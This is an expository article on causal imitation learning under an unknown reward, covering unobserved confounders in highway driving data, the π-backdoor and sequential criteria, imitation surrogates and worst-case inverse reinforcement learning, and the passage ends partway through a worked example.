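# Causal imitation learning with an unknown reward: inferring a surrogate reward from demonstrations

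## The problem of learning from an expert without knowing the reward

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task from records of an expert doing it. Reinforcement learning, which is better known, needs a reward, a number that scores each attempt. Engineers use imitation when they cannot specify a reward, or when trial and error would be too expensive or dangerous. Both problems arise in driving, because it is hard to write a formula for good driving that covers every situation on the road, and an agent that experiments in traffic endangers other people. Footage of competent drivers, however, is easy to get. Causal imitation learning is a newer line of work, much of it from Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University, on the case where the expert saw things that the recordings don't show.

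### Highway traffic seen from a drone

In 2017 and 2018, researchers from RWTH Aachen University flew a camera drone beside German highways around Cologne to film traffic. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes the 60 recordings they made at six locations, which total 16.5 hours. Software extracted the paths of 110,000 cars and trucks from the footage. Each recording covers about 420 metres of road, so the median vehicle is in view for only 13.6 seconds. The dataset gives each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration during that time, both along the road and across it. The researchers wanted data for testing the safety of automated vehicles, and they chose a drone partly because drivers hardly notice one and so drive as they normally would.

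Suppose an engineer wants to use such footage to teach a program when to speed up and slow down behind another car. Nobody scored the driving or asked the drivers what they were trying to achieve. They presumably wanted some mixture of speed, comfort and safety, in proportions they could not have stated themselves. The footage also doesn't show the lights of the car in front, which the driver behind could see and react to.

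The missing lights do more harm than most gaps in data because they can make a program mistake a correlation for cause and effect. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives a simplified case. A lead car in the slow lane switches on its indicator, the driver coming up in the fast lane brakes, and the lead car pulls out. If this happens every time the indicator comes on, and never without it, then in footage that doesn't show indicators, the lead car pulls out exactly when the other car brakes. A program that takes this pattern for cause and effect will infer that it can keep the lead car in the slow lane by accelerating, which can end in a crash on a real road. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) uses a similar example, based on the tail light of the car in front,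 that later papers from the same group reuse.

### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert's observations and actions, without the reward. In the highway case, the recording also lacks some of the expert's observations. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action from what the agent observes. If X is the action (accelerate or not) and Z is the recorded positions and speeds, a policy is a table or function π(x | z). Many tasks involve several actions in a row, each with its own rule. The *policy scope* lists the observations each action may depend on.

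The *true reward* is the performance measure the designers care about, and the agent does not know it. A *surrogate reward* is the reward function that the agent infers and uses instead. A policy's *expected reward* is the average reward the agent would earn by following that policy in the environment.

The two main ways to learn a policy from demonstrations are behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Behavioral cloning doesn't use a reward. The engineer chooses which observations the agent should take into account, estimates from the demonstrations how often the expert took each action given those observations, and has the agent act with the same frequencies. In IRL, the engineer first specifies a hypothesis class, which is a set of reward functions they consider possible. The algorithm picks a surrogate reward from this set that favours the expert's behaviour, then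 computes a policy that does well under it. Practical algorithms alternate between these last two steps, often as a game in which the policy is trained against the candidate reward under which it falls furthest short of the expert.

When the expert is mediocre, inferring a reward can produce a better policy than copying the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small driving example in which Z is a single bit summarising the surrounding traffic. The true reward is 1 if the driver accelerates when Z = 0 or holds back when Z = 1, and 0 otherwise. The expert ignores the traffic and accelerates on a coin flip, so both the expert and a clone of it earn 0.5 on average. The IRL agent is also given the form of the reward, αx + βz − γxz with 0 < α < γ, where x is 1 if the driver accelerates and 0 otherwise, but not the values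 of the three coefficients. Accelerating adds α to the reward when Z = 0, which is positive, and α − γ when Z = 1, which is negative. Accelerating exactly when Z = 0 is therefore the best policy for every reward of this form, and it earns 1 under the true reward.

The coin flips gave the agent only a level to beat. All of the improvement came from the restriction on α and γ, which somebody had to know in advance. Cloning has no step that could use such knowledge. When it works as intended, it reproduces the expert's results, including the bad ones, so its expected reward equals the expert's.

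### A language for what the camera missed

To reason about the tail light one needs a description of the traffic that covers both what happened in the recordings and what would happen with a different driver. A *structural causal model* is a set of functions and random inputs that generate every variable, including under interventions. For the highway, write L for the tail light and Y for the reward. The positions and speeds Z and a random input U vary from one stretch of traffic to the next, and three functions produce the rest:

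- L ← f_L(Z, U)
- X ← f_X(Z, L)
- Y ← f_Y(X, Z, L)

The middle line describes the human driver, who looks at both the traffic and the light before choosing an acceleration. The agent never sees these functions, but it can have a *causal diagram*, a graph showing which variables directly affect which others and where there are hidden common causes. Here the diagram has four nodes, with arrows from Z to L, X and Y, from L to X and Y, and from X to Y. By convention, a two-headed arrow connects two variables that share a cause with no node of its own.

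An arrow only allows for an influence, so leaving one out is the stronger claim. An engineer who deletes the arrow from L to Y is claiming that the tail light can affect how good the driving is only through the driver's reaction to it. Many models fit any one diagram, and they can differ in every number.

L is an *unobserved confounder*: a variable missing from the recordings that affects both the expert's action and its outcome. It matters because the agent will not be replaying the recordings. It will be driving. The notation do(π) stands for the intervention that replaces the expert's decision rule with the policy π. In the model above this means deleting f_X, putting π in its place and leaving the other functions alone. Side by side, the distribution of the reward under the expert and under the policy are

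P(y) = Σ P(z) P(l | z) P(x | z, l) P(y | x, z, l)

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) P(l | z) π(x | z) P(y | x, z, l)

where both sums run over all values of z, l and x. Only one factor differs. The expert's choice depends on the light, and the policy's choice cannot. The expert's expected reward is E[Y], and the policy's is E[Y | do(π)].

Recovery rates in a clinic's records can differ widely from the rates the clinic would see if it gave everyone the same treatment. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic where age determines both treatment and recovery, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover if it is below 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the records show that 37.5%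 of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do, because only the oldest patients get treatment 0. But 40% would recover if everyone got treatment 0, and only 30% if everyone got treatment 1. An agent that sees treatments and recoveries but not ages would therefore pick the worse treatment, and a larger sample would make it more confident in that choice.

### Open and blocked paths

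Causal diagrams provide a test for whether two variables can carry information about each other once a given set of variables is observed. A path is any sequence of arrows that links the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that has one of the path's arrows leaving it. The set also blocks a path if two of the path's arrowheads meet at a variable, called a *collider*, and the set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. Otherwise, the path is open. If the set blocks every path between the two variables, it *d-separates* them, and they are independent given the set in every model that fits the diagram. If any path is open, they are dependent given the set in at least one such model.

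Backdoor paths, which start with an arrow pointing into the action, cause trouble for imitation because they connect action and reward without carrying the action's effect. The highway diagram has four. Three run through the positions and speeds Z, such as X ← Z → Y, and observing Z blocks them. The fourth is X ← L → Y. Only observing L could block it, and the camera did not record L. So even among moments with identical positions and speeds, comparing drivers who accelerated with drivers who did not mixes the effect of accelerating with the effect of the light.

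Extra observations can harm an imitator when they are colliders, variables influenced by two or more others. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates an ant-shaped robot that has to find its way through a maze. The expert can see which way the robot's torso points. The imitator cannot, but it has a compass whose reading depends on both the torso's orientation and a hidden wind that also makes the goal easier or harder to reach. The path from action X to reward Y is X ← orientation → compass ← wind → Y. This path is blocked as long as the imitator ignores the compass, but it opens once the compass becomes an input to the policy. The imitator may then learn that the expert turns right whenever the needle points east, a rule that held in the wind during the demonstrations but makes the robot turn into walls in a different wind.

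### Why the recordings cannot settle a policy's value

The most direct approach would be to compute E[Y | do(π)] for each available policy and choose the policy with the highest value. Statisticians can often do this when the outcome is recorded, even with some confounding, but the approach fails when the reward is unknown.

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the reward under a policy is never identifiable when the reward is missing from the recordings. We can make two versions of any model that fits the diagram by changing only the function and the random input that produce Y. Whatever the driver does, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 in one version and 0.1 in the other. Both versions fit the diagram, because an arrow permits an influence but doesn't require one. They also generate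 the same footage, because Y isn't recorded. But a policy's expected reward is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, so the footage can't determine it.

In each of these two models all policies are equally good, so the pair leaves open whether the data fix the ranking of policies. If they did, an agent could choose the best policy without knowing the exact values. An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that the data need not fix the ranking either. The driver accelerates 90% of the time at random, and the distance to the car in front, a recorded variable Y with values 0 and 1, equals X. The designers score the distance by a reward αY, with α unknown. A policy that accelerates with probability p then has expected reward αp, so always accelerating is the best policy if α is positive and the worst if α is negative. The coefficient plays no part in generating the footage, so changing its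 size or sign leaves every recorded frequency the same.

This example contains no confounder. The driver's randomness affects the distance only through the driver's own action, and the footage shows correctly what acceleration does to distance. The missing score is thus an obstacle in its own right, and a camera that caught every tail light would not remove it. (IRL has a related ambiguity even in fully recorded environments, where many different rewards favour the same behaviour.)

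### Doing at least as well as the expert

What remains possible is a comparison. The agent looks for a policy that satisfies

E[Y | do(π)] ≥ E[Y]

without knowing the value of either side. If the expert's performance reaches some satisfactory level τ, the agent's does too. Zhang and colleagues aim for equality, a policy that reproduces the expert's whole distribution of rewards. Ruan and colleagues and Bareinboim and colleagues ask only for the inequality, which leaves room for improvement. The difference between the sides, the expert's expected reward minus the imitator's, is the *performance gap*. It is negative when the imitator does better.

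The distance example shows how two average rewards can be compared when neither can be computed. The expert's average reward is 0.9α and the policy's is αp, so the gap is α(0.9 − p). Cloning sets p = 0.9, which makes the gap zero for every α, positive or negative. The clone and the expert produce the same distances equally often, so any way of scoring distances gives them the same average. If IRL is given that α is positive, it sets p = 1 and gets α instead of 0.9α, but if that information is wrong and α is negative, the same policy does worse than the expert.

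The comparison assumes that the expert performs well, which no algorithm can confirm from the demonstrations because they contain no scores. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption an "expectation (or rather hope)". There may be good grounds for it in a hospital or a flight school. There are fewer for the highway footage, because the Aachen team wanted natural behaviour, which includes tailgating, and filmed whoever drove past. A policy that matches the average of those 110,000 vehicles is guaranteed only to be as good as that average.

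### Two versions of the unknown reward

The literature uses "unknown reward" for two situations. In the work of Ruan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Tagor and colleagues, the reward signal Y is hidden. Y is a variable in the causal model with its own function and possibly unrecorded inputs, such as the tail light, but its values never appear in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues treat a case in which the outcomes Y are recorded but the function that scores them is unknown. Y is then something like the distance between two cars, which the footage shows, and the true reward is R(Y), where R is the unknown function.

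An unknown scoring function is a much milder problem than a hidden reward signal. The recordings show how often each outcome occurred under the expert, so the expert's expected reward under any candidate scoring function R is a simple average. The agent still has to work out how often each outcome would occur under a new policy, but this is a causal question about recorded variables and does not depend on R. When the signal is hidden, the agent does not even know which events produced a good result. Its surrogate reward has to be a function of the recorded actions and observations, r(x, z), which stands for the average of Y over all unrecorded variables. Ruan and colleagues therefore consider all causal models that fit the diagram and the recordings, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues consider a range of scoring functions.

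One can also read the milder problem as a special case of the harder one, in which the hidden reward R(Y) depends only on recorded variables. An engineer who adopts the milder version therefore assumes that the recorded outcomes include everything the designers care about, even if nobody can say how they would weigh those outcomes. The highway footage may satisfy this assumption if only distances and speeds matter. The assumption fails if good driving also includes not frightening the passengers, and no choice of R over recorded distances can make up for that missing information.

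## Deciding whether the expert's performance can be matched at all

An engineer with a causal diagram and a list of what the imitator can observe should first check whether any policy based on those observations could match the expert. Sometimes none can, no matter how much of the expert's behavior is recorded or how accurately the program copies it. Zhang and colleagues developed an exact test for tasks with one action, and members of the same group later extended it to sequences of actions. The test requires only the diagram, so the engineer can run it before collecting any data.

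### The tail light in numbers

The tail-light example of Zhang and colleagues gives every variable in the highway model the value 0 or 1. The traffic Z and the hidden influence U are independent fair coin flips. The symbol ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. Three functions produce the rest:

- L ← Z ⊕ U
- X ← Z ⊕ ¬L
- Y ← X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The tail light L agrees with the traffic bit when U = 0 and differs from it when U = 1. The driver looks at both and accelerates (X = 1) exactly when they agree. Under this reward function that is the right rule. When light and traffic agree, Z ⊕ L is 0 and the reward is X, so accelerating pays. When they differ, the reward is ¬X, so holding back pays. The driver therefore earns 1 in all four cases, which are equally likely:

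| Z | U | L | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The camera records only Z and X. In these data, the driver accelerates half of the time whether Z is 0 or 1, and so appears to flip a coin and ignore the traffic. A clone that has learned these frequencies perfectly also chooses X by a coin flip. Z ⊕ L always equals U, so the clone's reward is X ⊕ U. Because the clone chooses X without knowing U, the two differ half of the time, and the clone earns 0.5 on average while the expert earns 1.

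Every rule for choosing X from Z earns exactly 0.5, because U is independent of Z and the recorded traffic therefore does not help to predict it. Longer footage would make the estimates more precise but would not raise this reward.

An imitator can sometimes match the expert without one of the expert's inputs. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a car that has cameras but no microphone. Three fair coin flips, F, B and S, determine whether there are cars in front, behind and to the side. A horn sounds when F ⊕ B ⊕ S is 1, and the human driver chooses the action X in response to the horn. The reward is ¬X ⊕ F ⊕ B ⊕ S, which is always 1 for this driver. The imitator can see F, B and S through its cameras, so it can compute F ⊕ B ⊕ S and also get a reward of 1. Without a side camera, every policy based on F and B has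 an expected reward of 0.5. The drone is in the same position as the car without the side camera, because it doesn't record U.

### Two environments with the same footage

An analyst cannot tell from the recordings alone whether a policy can match the expert's reward distribution. Suppose the recordings contain only the driver's action X, which is set by an unrecorded coin flip U, so that X = U. If the hidden reward is Y = X, the expert's reward is 1 half of the time, and a policy that flips its own coin gets the same distribution. If the hidden reward is Y = X ⊕ U, the expert's reward is always 0, but any policy that can't see U gets 0 only half of the time. The recordings look the same in both cases because X is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

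With Y = X ⊕ U, the imitator happens to earn more than the expert. If we swap the two values of the reward, so that Y = ¬(X ⊕ U), the recordings look the same, but the expert always earns 1 and the imitator averages 0.5.

The diagrams can differ, though. When the reward depends on X ⊕ U, a hidden cause affects both the action and the reward, so the diagram needs a two-headed arrow between them.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define success relative to a diagram. The expert's performance is *imitable* if some policy that the agent can compute from the recorded data gives the reward the same distribution as under the expert in every model that fits the diagram. A positive result guarantees that the agent can match the expert, but a negative one doesn't rule out a match in the actual environment. For instance, the diagram with the two-headed arrow also fits the environment in which Y = X, where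 a clone does exactly as well as the expert.

### The π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single action X, the expert's performance is imitable if and only if some set of observations satisfies the *π-backdoor criterion*. The imitator must have access to every observation in the set, and the set must d-separate X from Y after every arrow leaving X is deleted from the diagram, which leaves only backdoor paths between them. They also prove that the imitator can match the expert's performance by cloning the expert's action frequencies given such a set.

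The highway diagram fails because of the path X ← L → Y. Without the arrow from L to the unmeasured variable Y, the set {Z} would pass. Cloning the driver's acceleration given positions and speeds would then be safe, even though the camera never recorded a light.

To see why a blocking set is enough, compare the reward under the expert and under a policy:

P(y) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) π(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

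do(x) means setting the action to x, and the sums run over x and z. The first line holds only if Z blocks the backdoor paths. In that case, among moments with the same z, the outcomes when drivers chose x have the same distribution as the outcomes we would get by setting the action to x. Nobody can compute the last factor, since Y is hidden, but it is the same in both lines, so choosing π(x | z) = P(x | z) makes the two lines equal.

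The proof that the criterion is necessary generalises the tail-light trick. If no available set blocks the paths, a chain of hidden common causes links X to Y, either directly or through observations: X shares a hidden cause with one observation, which shares another with the next, until the chain reaches Y. Zhang and colleagues make each hidden cause a fair coin flip and each variable the exclusive-or of its inputs. Every coin then reaches Y by two routes and cancels out, so the expert's reward is constant. When a policy chooses the action instead, the coin behind X reaches Y by only one route and no longer cancels. A policy can learn only combinations of the coins from the observations on the chain, not the value of the coin behind X, so it cannot compensate and the reward becomes a coin flip.

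The same proof shows that if any set works, so does the set of all available observations upstream of the reward, so an engineer only has to check that one. The theorem also shows that ordinary behavioral cloning is sound if the imitator sees everything that directly influences the expert's action and no hidden cause affects both that action and something else. In that case, the expert's own inputs block every backdoor path.

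Zhang and colleagues measured how much a collider can harm a cloned policy, using a modified version of the highway data that also records whether a car on the left is braking. This braking is a collider, like the compass in the ant's maze, because both the tail light and the weather influence it. The weather also affects the reward. The researchers trained two policies on the same recordings with the same kind of neural network. The policy that used only the front car's velocity reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost perfectly, with an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions) of 0.0018. For the policy that also used the left car's braking, the distance was 0.2937.

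### When the imitator acts more than once

Driving involves many decisions, and each one changes the situation in which the driver makes the next. Statisticians already had a backdoor criterion for sequences, which Judea Pearl and James Robins developed for estimating the effects of a series of treatments. Kumor and colleagues show that an imitator can satisfy it and still fail. In their example U₁ and U₂ are hidden coin flips, and

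- X₁ ← U₁
- Z ← U₁ ⊕ U₂
- X₂ ← Z
- Y ← ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂)

Each coin appears twice in the expert's reward, so that reward is always 1. The imitator has to guess X₁, and then earns 0.5 on average whatever it does with X₂. The older criterion allows an analyst to use the recorded X₁ when studying X₂. The value of U₁ can be inferred from X₁ in the demonstrations, but not when the imitator is acting, because X₁ is then its own guess.

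The *sequential π-backdoor criterion* of Kumor and colleagues takes this handover into account. The engineer picks a set of inputs for every action from the observations recorded before it. To check an action, the engineer redraws the diagram as though the imitator had already taken over all later actions, removing the arrows into each of them and adding arrows from its chosen inputs. The action passes if at least one of two conditions holds in the redrawn diagram:

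- its inputs d-separate it from the reward once the arrows that leave it are gone, as in the test for a single action
- no chain of arrows leads from it to the reward

If every action passes, the imitator can clone each action given its chosen inputs and match the expert.

The second condition allows a later action to repair an earlier one that the imitator cannot clone. For example, a diagram might have the chain X₁ → W → X₂ → Y, an arrow from Z to Y, and a hidden common cause U of X₁ and Z. The imitator sees Z only after choosing X₁. In a simple model of this diagram, U is a coin flip, X₁ and Z both equal U, W copies X₁, the expert's X₂ copies W, and the reward Y is 1 if X₂ equals Z and 0 otherwise. The expert always earns 1. The imitator can only guess X₁, so W differs from Z half of the time. If the imitator's second action copies W, as the expert's did, it earns 0.5 on average.

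But X₂ can follow Z instead. In the recordings X₂ always equals Z, so a clone of X₂ given Z learns that rule and earns a reward of 1 every time. The imitator still guesses badly at X₁, and W is still wrong half of the time, but neither affects the reward any longer. Kumor and colleagues show that the task would no longer be imitable if Z arrived only after X₂, so a slow sensor can make an expert impossible to match even if nothing else about the task changes.

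The choice of inputs for one action can therefore decide whether an earlier action meets the criterion. In the same diagram, W, X₁ or Z is a valid input for X₂ considered alone, but X₁ meets the criterion only if X₂ uses Z. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kumor and colleagues avoid trying them all by working backwards from the reward and collecting the variables whose influence a later action could cut off. Their algorithm starts with X₂, adds W because X₂ could use X₁ instead of W, and adds X₁ because X₂ could use Z instead of either. If all the actions are collected, the expert is imitable and the algorithm also supplies the inputs for each action. If any action is missing, the expert is not imitable, provided the imitator could already use everything recorded before each action. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the diagram.

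### What the wrong inputs cost in practice

The examples built from coin flips are worst cases, so they don't show how much an engineer would normally lose by ignoring the criterion. Kumor and colleagues give some indication by simulating four small diagrams, each with two actions. For each diagram, they drew 10,000 random models with discrete variables, replaced the expert with clones, and measured the absolute gap between the expert's average reward and the clone's. They chose the clones' inputs in four ways: by the sequential criterion, by the criterion for single actions, by taking the expert's inputs that the imitator could see, and by taking everything the imitator could see.

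| Feature of the diagram | Sequential criterion | Single-action criterion | Expert's visible inputs | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z misleads the imitator | 0.04 ± 0.04% | 0.04 ± 0.03% | 0.05 ± 0.04% | 0.13 ± 0.18% |
| The imitator needs Z, which the expert doesn't use directly | 0.05 ± 0.03% | 0.05 ± 0.03% | 0.20 ± 0.25% | 0.05 ± 0.03% |
| The second action can repair the first | 0.04 ± 0.03% | verdict: not imitable | 0.27 ± 0.40% | 0.26 ± 0.39% |
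| No choice of inputs works | verdict: not imitable | verdict: not imitable | 0.19 ± 0.29% | 0.19 ± 0.29% |

Gaps of 0.04% or 0.05% are sampling noise. Of the two usual rules of thumb, using everything visible fails in the first row and using the expert's visible inputs fails in the second. In the third row, only the sequential criterion yields the unbiased clone.

The errors are small, however, even in the last row, where no policy comes with a guarantee. The clones there miss the expert's average by about 0.2%, compared with half of the whole reward in the tail-light example. Random models rarely contain influences that cancel as exactly as those coins do. The errors also vary widely, with the ± figure exceeding the average wherever a method goes wrong. A non-imitable diagram therefore means that the loss could be large, but doesn't show how large it is likely to be. Kumor and colleagues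 also built a model around continuous highway data, designed so that the choice of inputs would matter. In that model, neural networks came close to the expert when trained on the inputs from the sequential criterion, but not when trained on the other inputs.

An episode of a thousand steps has a diagram with thousands of variables. Tagor and colleagues consider the exact sequential criterion infeasible at that scale, partly because the sets of inputs become too large to learn from. They instead compute the inputs for a short sliding window of time steps and reuse the result throughout the episode. This is correct if variables influence each other only over a limited number of steps and their relations don't change over time.

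Even with suitable inputs, cloning performs worse as tasks get longer. In the simulations of Tagor and colleagues, a cloned ant-shaped robot achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large maze, where it takes about 700. A humanoid robot, which needed more than 1,000 steps, achieved 30.8%. Small prediction errors accumulate until the robot reaches places that the demonstrations never covered. The theorems do not account for these errors because they assume that the agent knows the expert's action frequencies exactly.

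The ant's maze is not imitable by the strict definition because the imitator cannot see which way the robot's torso points. Tagor and colleagues clone the expert anyway, arguing that the remaining observations contain enough information about its choices to come close to the expert's performance. The 88.9% result supports their argument for that maze but does not guarantee that it holds for others.

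### Imitable and identifiable are different properties

An agent's ability to match the expert does not imply that it can work out what it will earn, or vice versa. In the earlier example of the distance to the car in front, no hidden cause interferes, and a clone matches the expert whatever the unknown coefficient α is. The expert is therefore imitable, although what the expert and the clone earn is not identifiable.

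For a case of the opposite kind, suppose that the recordings include the reward Y itself, and that a hidden cause links it to X. The following functions come from an example by Zhang and colleagues:

- X ← U_X ⊕ U_Y
- W ← X ⊕ U_W
- Y ← W ⊕ U_Y

Let U_X be 1 with probability 0.9, U_W be 1 with probability 0.1, and U_Y be a fair coin flip. In the expert's outcome, U_Y cancels out and leaves U_X ⊕ U_W, which equals 1 with probability 0.82. If a policy replaces the expert's choice of X, U_Y no longer cancels, so the outcome is 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the policy does.

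An analyst can calculate that 0.5 from the recordings with the front-door formula. The hidden cause doesn't directly affect W, so the analyst can estimate X's effect on W directly from the recordings. To estimate W's effect on Y, the analyst compares cases with the same X and then averages over X. Combining the two gives the effect of X on Y. The agent then knows exactly how well each policy would perform, and that none matches the expert.

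### Matching a recorded variable in place of the reward

The expert's performance can be matched in the same model if Zhang and colleagues change just one probability, setting U_Y to 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The expert's outcome is still 1 with probability 0.82. The front-door formula now gives a probability of 0.82 for always choosing X = 0 and 0.18 for always choosing X = 1, so a policy that always chooses 0 matches the expert. A policy that copied the expert's action frequencies would choose 0 only 82% of the time and get an outcome of 1 with probability of about 0.70.

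The diagram hasn't changed, and by the π-backdoor criterion it is still not imitable. But the recorded frequencies rule out many of the models that fit the diagram. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *practically imitable* if one policy matches it in every model that fits both the diagram and the recorded data.

This calculation used a recorded outcome. When the reward is hidden, the agent needs a recorded variable to stand in for it, which Zhang and colleagues call an *imitation surrogate*. It is a variable S, or a set of them, that screens the action off from the reward: once we know S, learning that somebody has changed the policy tells us nothing more about Y. In the chain X → W → S → Y with a hidden cause behind X and S, the surrogate is S. For any policy π,

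P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | s) P(s | do(π))

where the sum runs over the values of S. The agent doesn't know P(y | s), but that factor is the same for the expert and the imitator. It is therefore enough to find a policy under which S has the distribution seen in the demonstrations.

If X and S take two values each and the policy has no inputs, this is one linear equation. Write p for the recorded probability that S = 1, and p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities under X = 0 and X = 1. The policy must choose X = 1 with probability

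π(1) = (p − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Zhang and colleagues print the formulas for the two actions the wrong way round. A solution exists only if p lies between p₀ and p₁. With S in place of the outcome in the numerical example, p and p₀ are both 0.82, so π(1) = 0. With the fair coin, p₀ and p₁ are both 0.5, so no mixture of the actions reaches 0.82. If S has many values, the policy must match the probability of each value, and there may be too few actions to do so.

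An imitation surrogate is very different from a surrogate reward. The agent reproduces the surrogate's recorded frequencies, without information about which values are good, instead of trying to score highly on it. Its performance then matches the expert's however the reward depends on S, but it has no way of improving on the expert.

Besides finding a surrogate, the agent must be able to compute how a policy would change the surrogate's distribution. When an available observation is a collider, this may be possible only for policies that ignore it, so narrowing the policy scope sometimes helps. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm searches for combinations of a surrogate and a narrower scope that make the calculation possible, then tries to solve for the policy. Any policy it returns is guaranteed to match the expert's performance, but a matching policy may exist even if the algorithm fails to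 find one. In a test that replaced W with pictures of handwritten digits, the L1 distance from the expert's rewards was 0.0634 for the resulting policy and 0.1900 for a plain clone.

This method can't handle the tail-light case because acceleration affects the reward directly in that diagram, with no recorded variable in between. Using the action X itself as the surrogate doesn't work either, because X is a collider between the policy and the tail light.

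### Objections to assuming a known diagram

All of these results assume that someone can supply the diagram. NeurIPS accepted the paper by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, and the most critical of its four reviewers called the assumption "very restrictive". The reviewer asked how anyone could know how many hidden confounders there are and what they affect, and what would happen to the learned policy if the diagram were wrong. The paper gave no error bounds for that case. The reviewer also wanted comparisons with established imitation algorithms on standard benchmarks.

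Zhang and colleagues replied with a small example of two environments that produce the same recordings, though the expert can be imitated in only one. They added that specialists in a field can often draw a diagram, that algorithms can learn parts of one from data, and that some mistakes in a diagram would show up as conflicts with the data. The area chair, who oversees the reviews and makes a recommendation, was persuaded. The chair reasoned that imitation can fail without assumptions, and that current practice relies on unexamined ones and "a hope that it'll just work". The chair recommended discarding the objection and giving the paper an oral presentation, despite scores of 5, 7, 7 and 6.

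The reply proves that some assumption is necessary, but not that engineers can justify this one. The example gives a reason to doubt that they can. Its two environments differ only in whether a hidden cause links the action to the reward, and no recording can test for that link because the reward is never recorded. Data can help identify the arrows between recorded variables, and some methods work with a partly known diagram, but the arrows into the reward have to come from knowledge of the task. Kumor and colleagues accept this knowledge as a "fundamental requirement" for any agent that faces hidden variables.

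Another reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues also questioned the need to specify those arrows. People turn to imitation when they find it hard to write down a reward, yet the method requires them to say which variables the reward depends on. The reviewer suggested that anyone who can do that could probably write the reward by hand. This overstates the problem, since listing speed, distance and comfort is much easier than deciding how to weigh them against each other. But if the list omits a variable, the method can wrongly guarantee that the expert's performance can be matched when the correct verdict is "not imitable".

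The same reviewer doubted the highway example because a self-driving car has its own cameras and will see the tail light, so only the training footage lacks it. Seeing the light while driving doesn't solve the problem, because the footage still doesn't show how drivers respond to it. But it does give the engineer a reason to record some drives from inside a car, which would show how often drivers respond in each way. More drone footage would not provide this information.

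Finally, the reviewer objected that reproducing the expert's whole distribution of rewards is unnecessary, and that a high average reward would be enough. A high average is easier to achieve in some environments, but it can't be guaranteed either if the diagram fails the π-backdoor criterion and the reward could be anything. In the models built from coin flips, the expert always receives the same reward. If that is the best possible reward, every policy also has a lower average reward than the expert. To rule out such rewards, the agent has to know something about the true reward beforehand.

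## Choosing a class of candidate rewards and setting up the worst-case game

Engineers who cannot write down a reward usually still know something about it. They may know that more distance to the car in front is better than less, or that collisions are always bad. In inverse reinforcement learning they use this knowledge to choose the hypothesis class C. The agent then looks for the policy whose largest performance gap over that set is as small as possible:

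ν = min_π max_r ( E[r] − E[r | do(π)] )

Here π ranges over the available policies and r over the candidates in C. E[r] is the expert's average reward under r, E[r | do(π)] is the average reward of policy π under r, and the result ν is the *value* of the game.

The inner maximization holds the policy fixed and finds the candidate reward under which that policy falls furthest short of the expert. Researchers often call this step a guess at the reward the expert was pursuing, since it picks a reward that makes the expert look good compared with the policy. The outer minimization is a planning step. If the reward were fixed, this step would be ordinary reinforcement learning, because the expert's average reward does not depend on π. But the worst candidate changes with the policy, so the agent needs a policy that keeps its largest shortfall across all candidates as small as possible.

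Ruan and colleagues let the inner step choose a whole causal model that fits the diagram and the recordings. But if the diagram allows the agent to predict how often each combination of actions and observations will occur under a policy, the model affects the game only through the average reward r(x, z) it assigns to each combination, so the inner step can choose a reward function instead.

### Three ranges for one coefficient

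The earlier example of the distance to the car in front, where Y = X and the reward is αY, can be solved by hand. The driver accelerates 90% of the time, so a policy that accelerates with probability p has a gap of α(0.9 − p). The hypothesis class is a range of values for α.

| Range for α | Worst α if p is below 0.9 | Worst α if p is above 0.9 | Best p | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.05 |
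| −1 to 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| any positive number | none, the gap has no limit | none, the gap approaches 0 | anything from 0.9 to 1 | 0 |

In the first row, accelerating more often than the expert is an improvement under every candidate reward, and the worst candidate is the one that makes the improvement smallest, α = 0.5. Under that candidate, always accelerating gives a gap of 0.5 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.05, so the agent beats the expert by at least 0.05. If the true α is 1, it beats the expert by 0.1.

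If α can be negative, any policy that departs from the expert's frequency does worse than the expert under some candidate reward. The only safe choice is to match the expert at p = 0.9, as behavioral cloning would have done.

The last row shows why the class needs a scale. Always accelerating has a gap of −0.1α, which is negative for every positive α but approaches 0 as α shrinks. Its worst-case gap is therefore 0, the same as the clone's, so the game does not rank one above the other. The published version of this example assumes only that α is positive and gives the value as −0.1α, which cannot be right because maximizing over α should give a number that does not depend on α. Its policy is still the best one for every positive α, but the program does not single it out unless α has a positive lower limit. α also needs an upper limit, because without one every p below 0.9 has an infinite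 worst-case gap.

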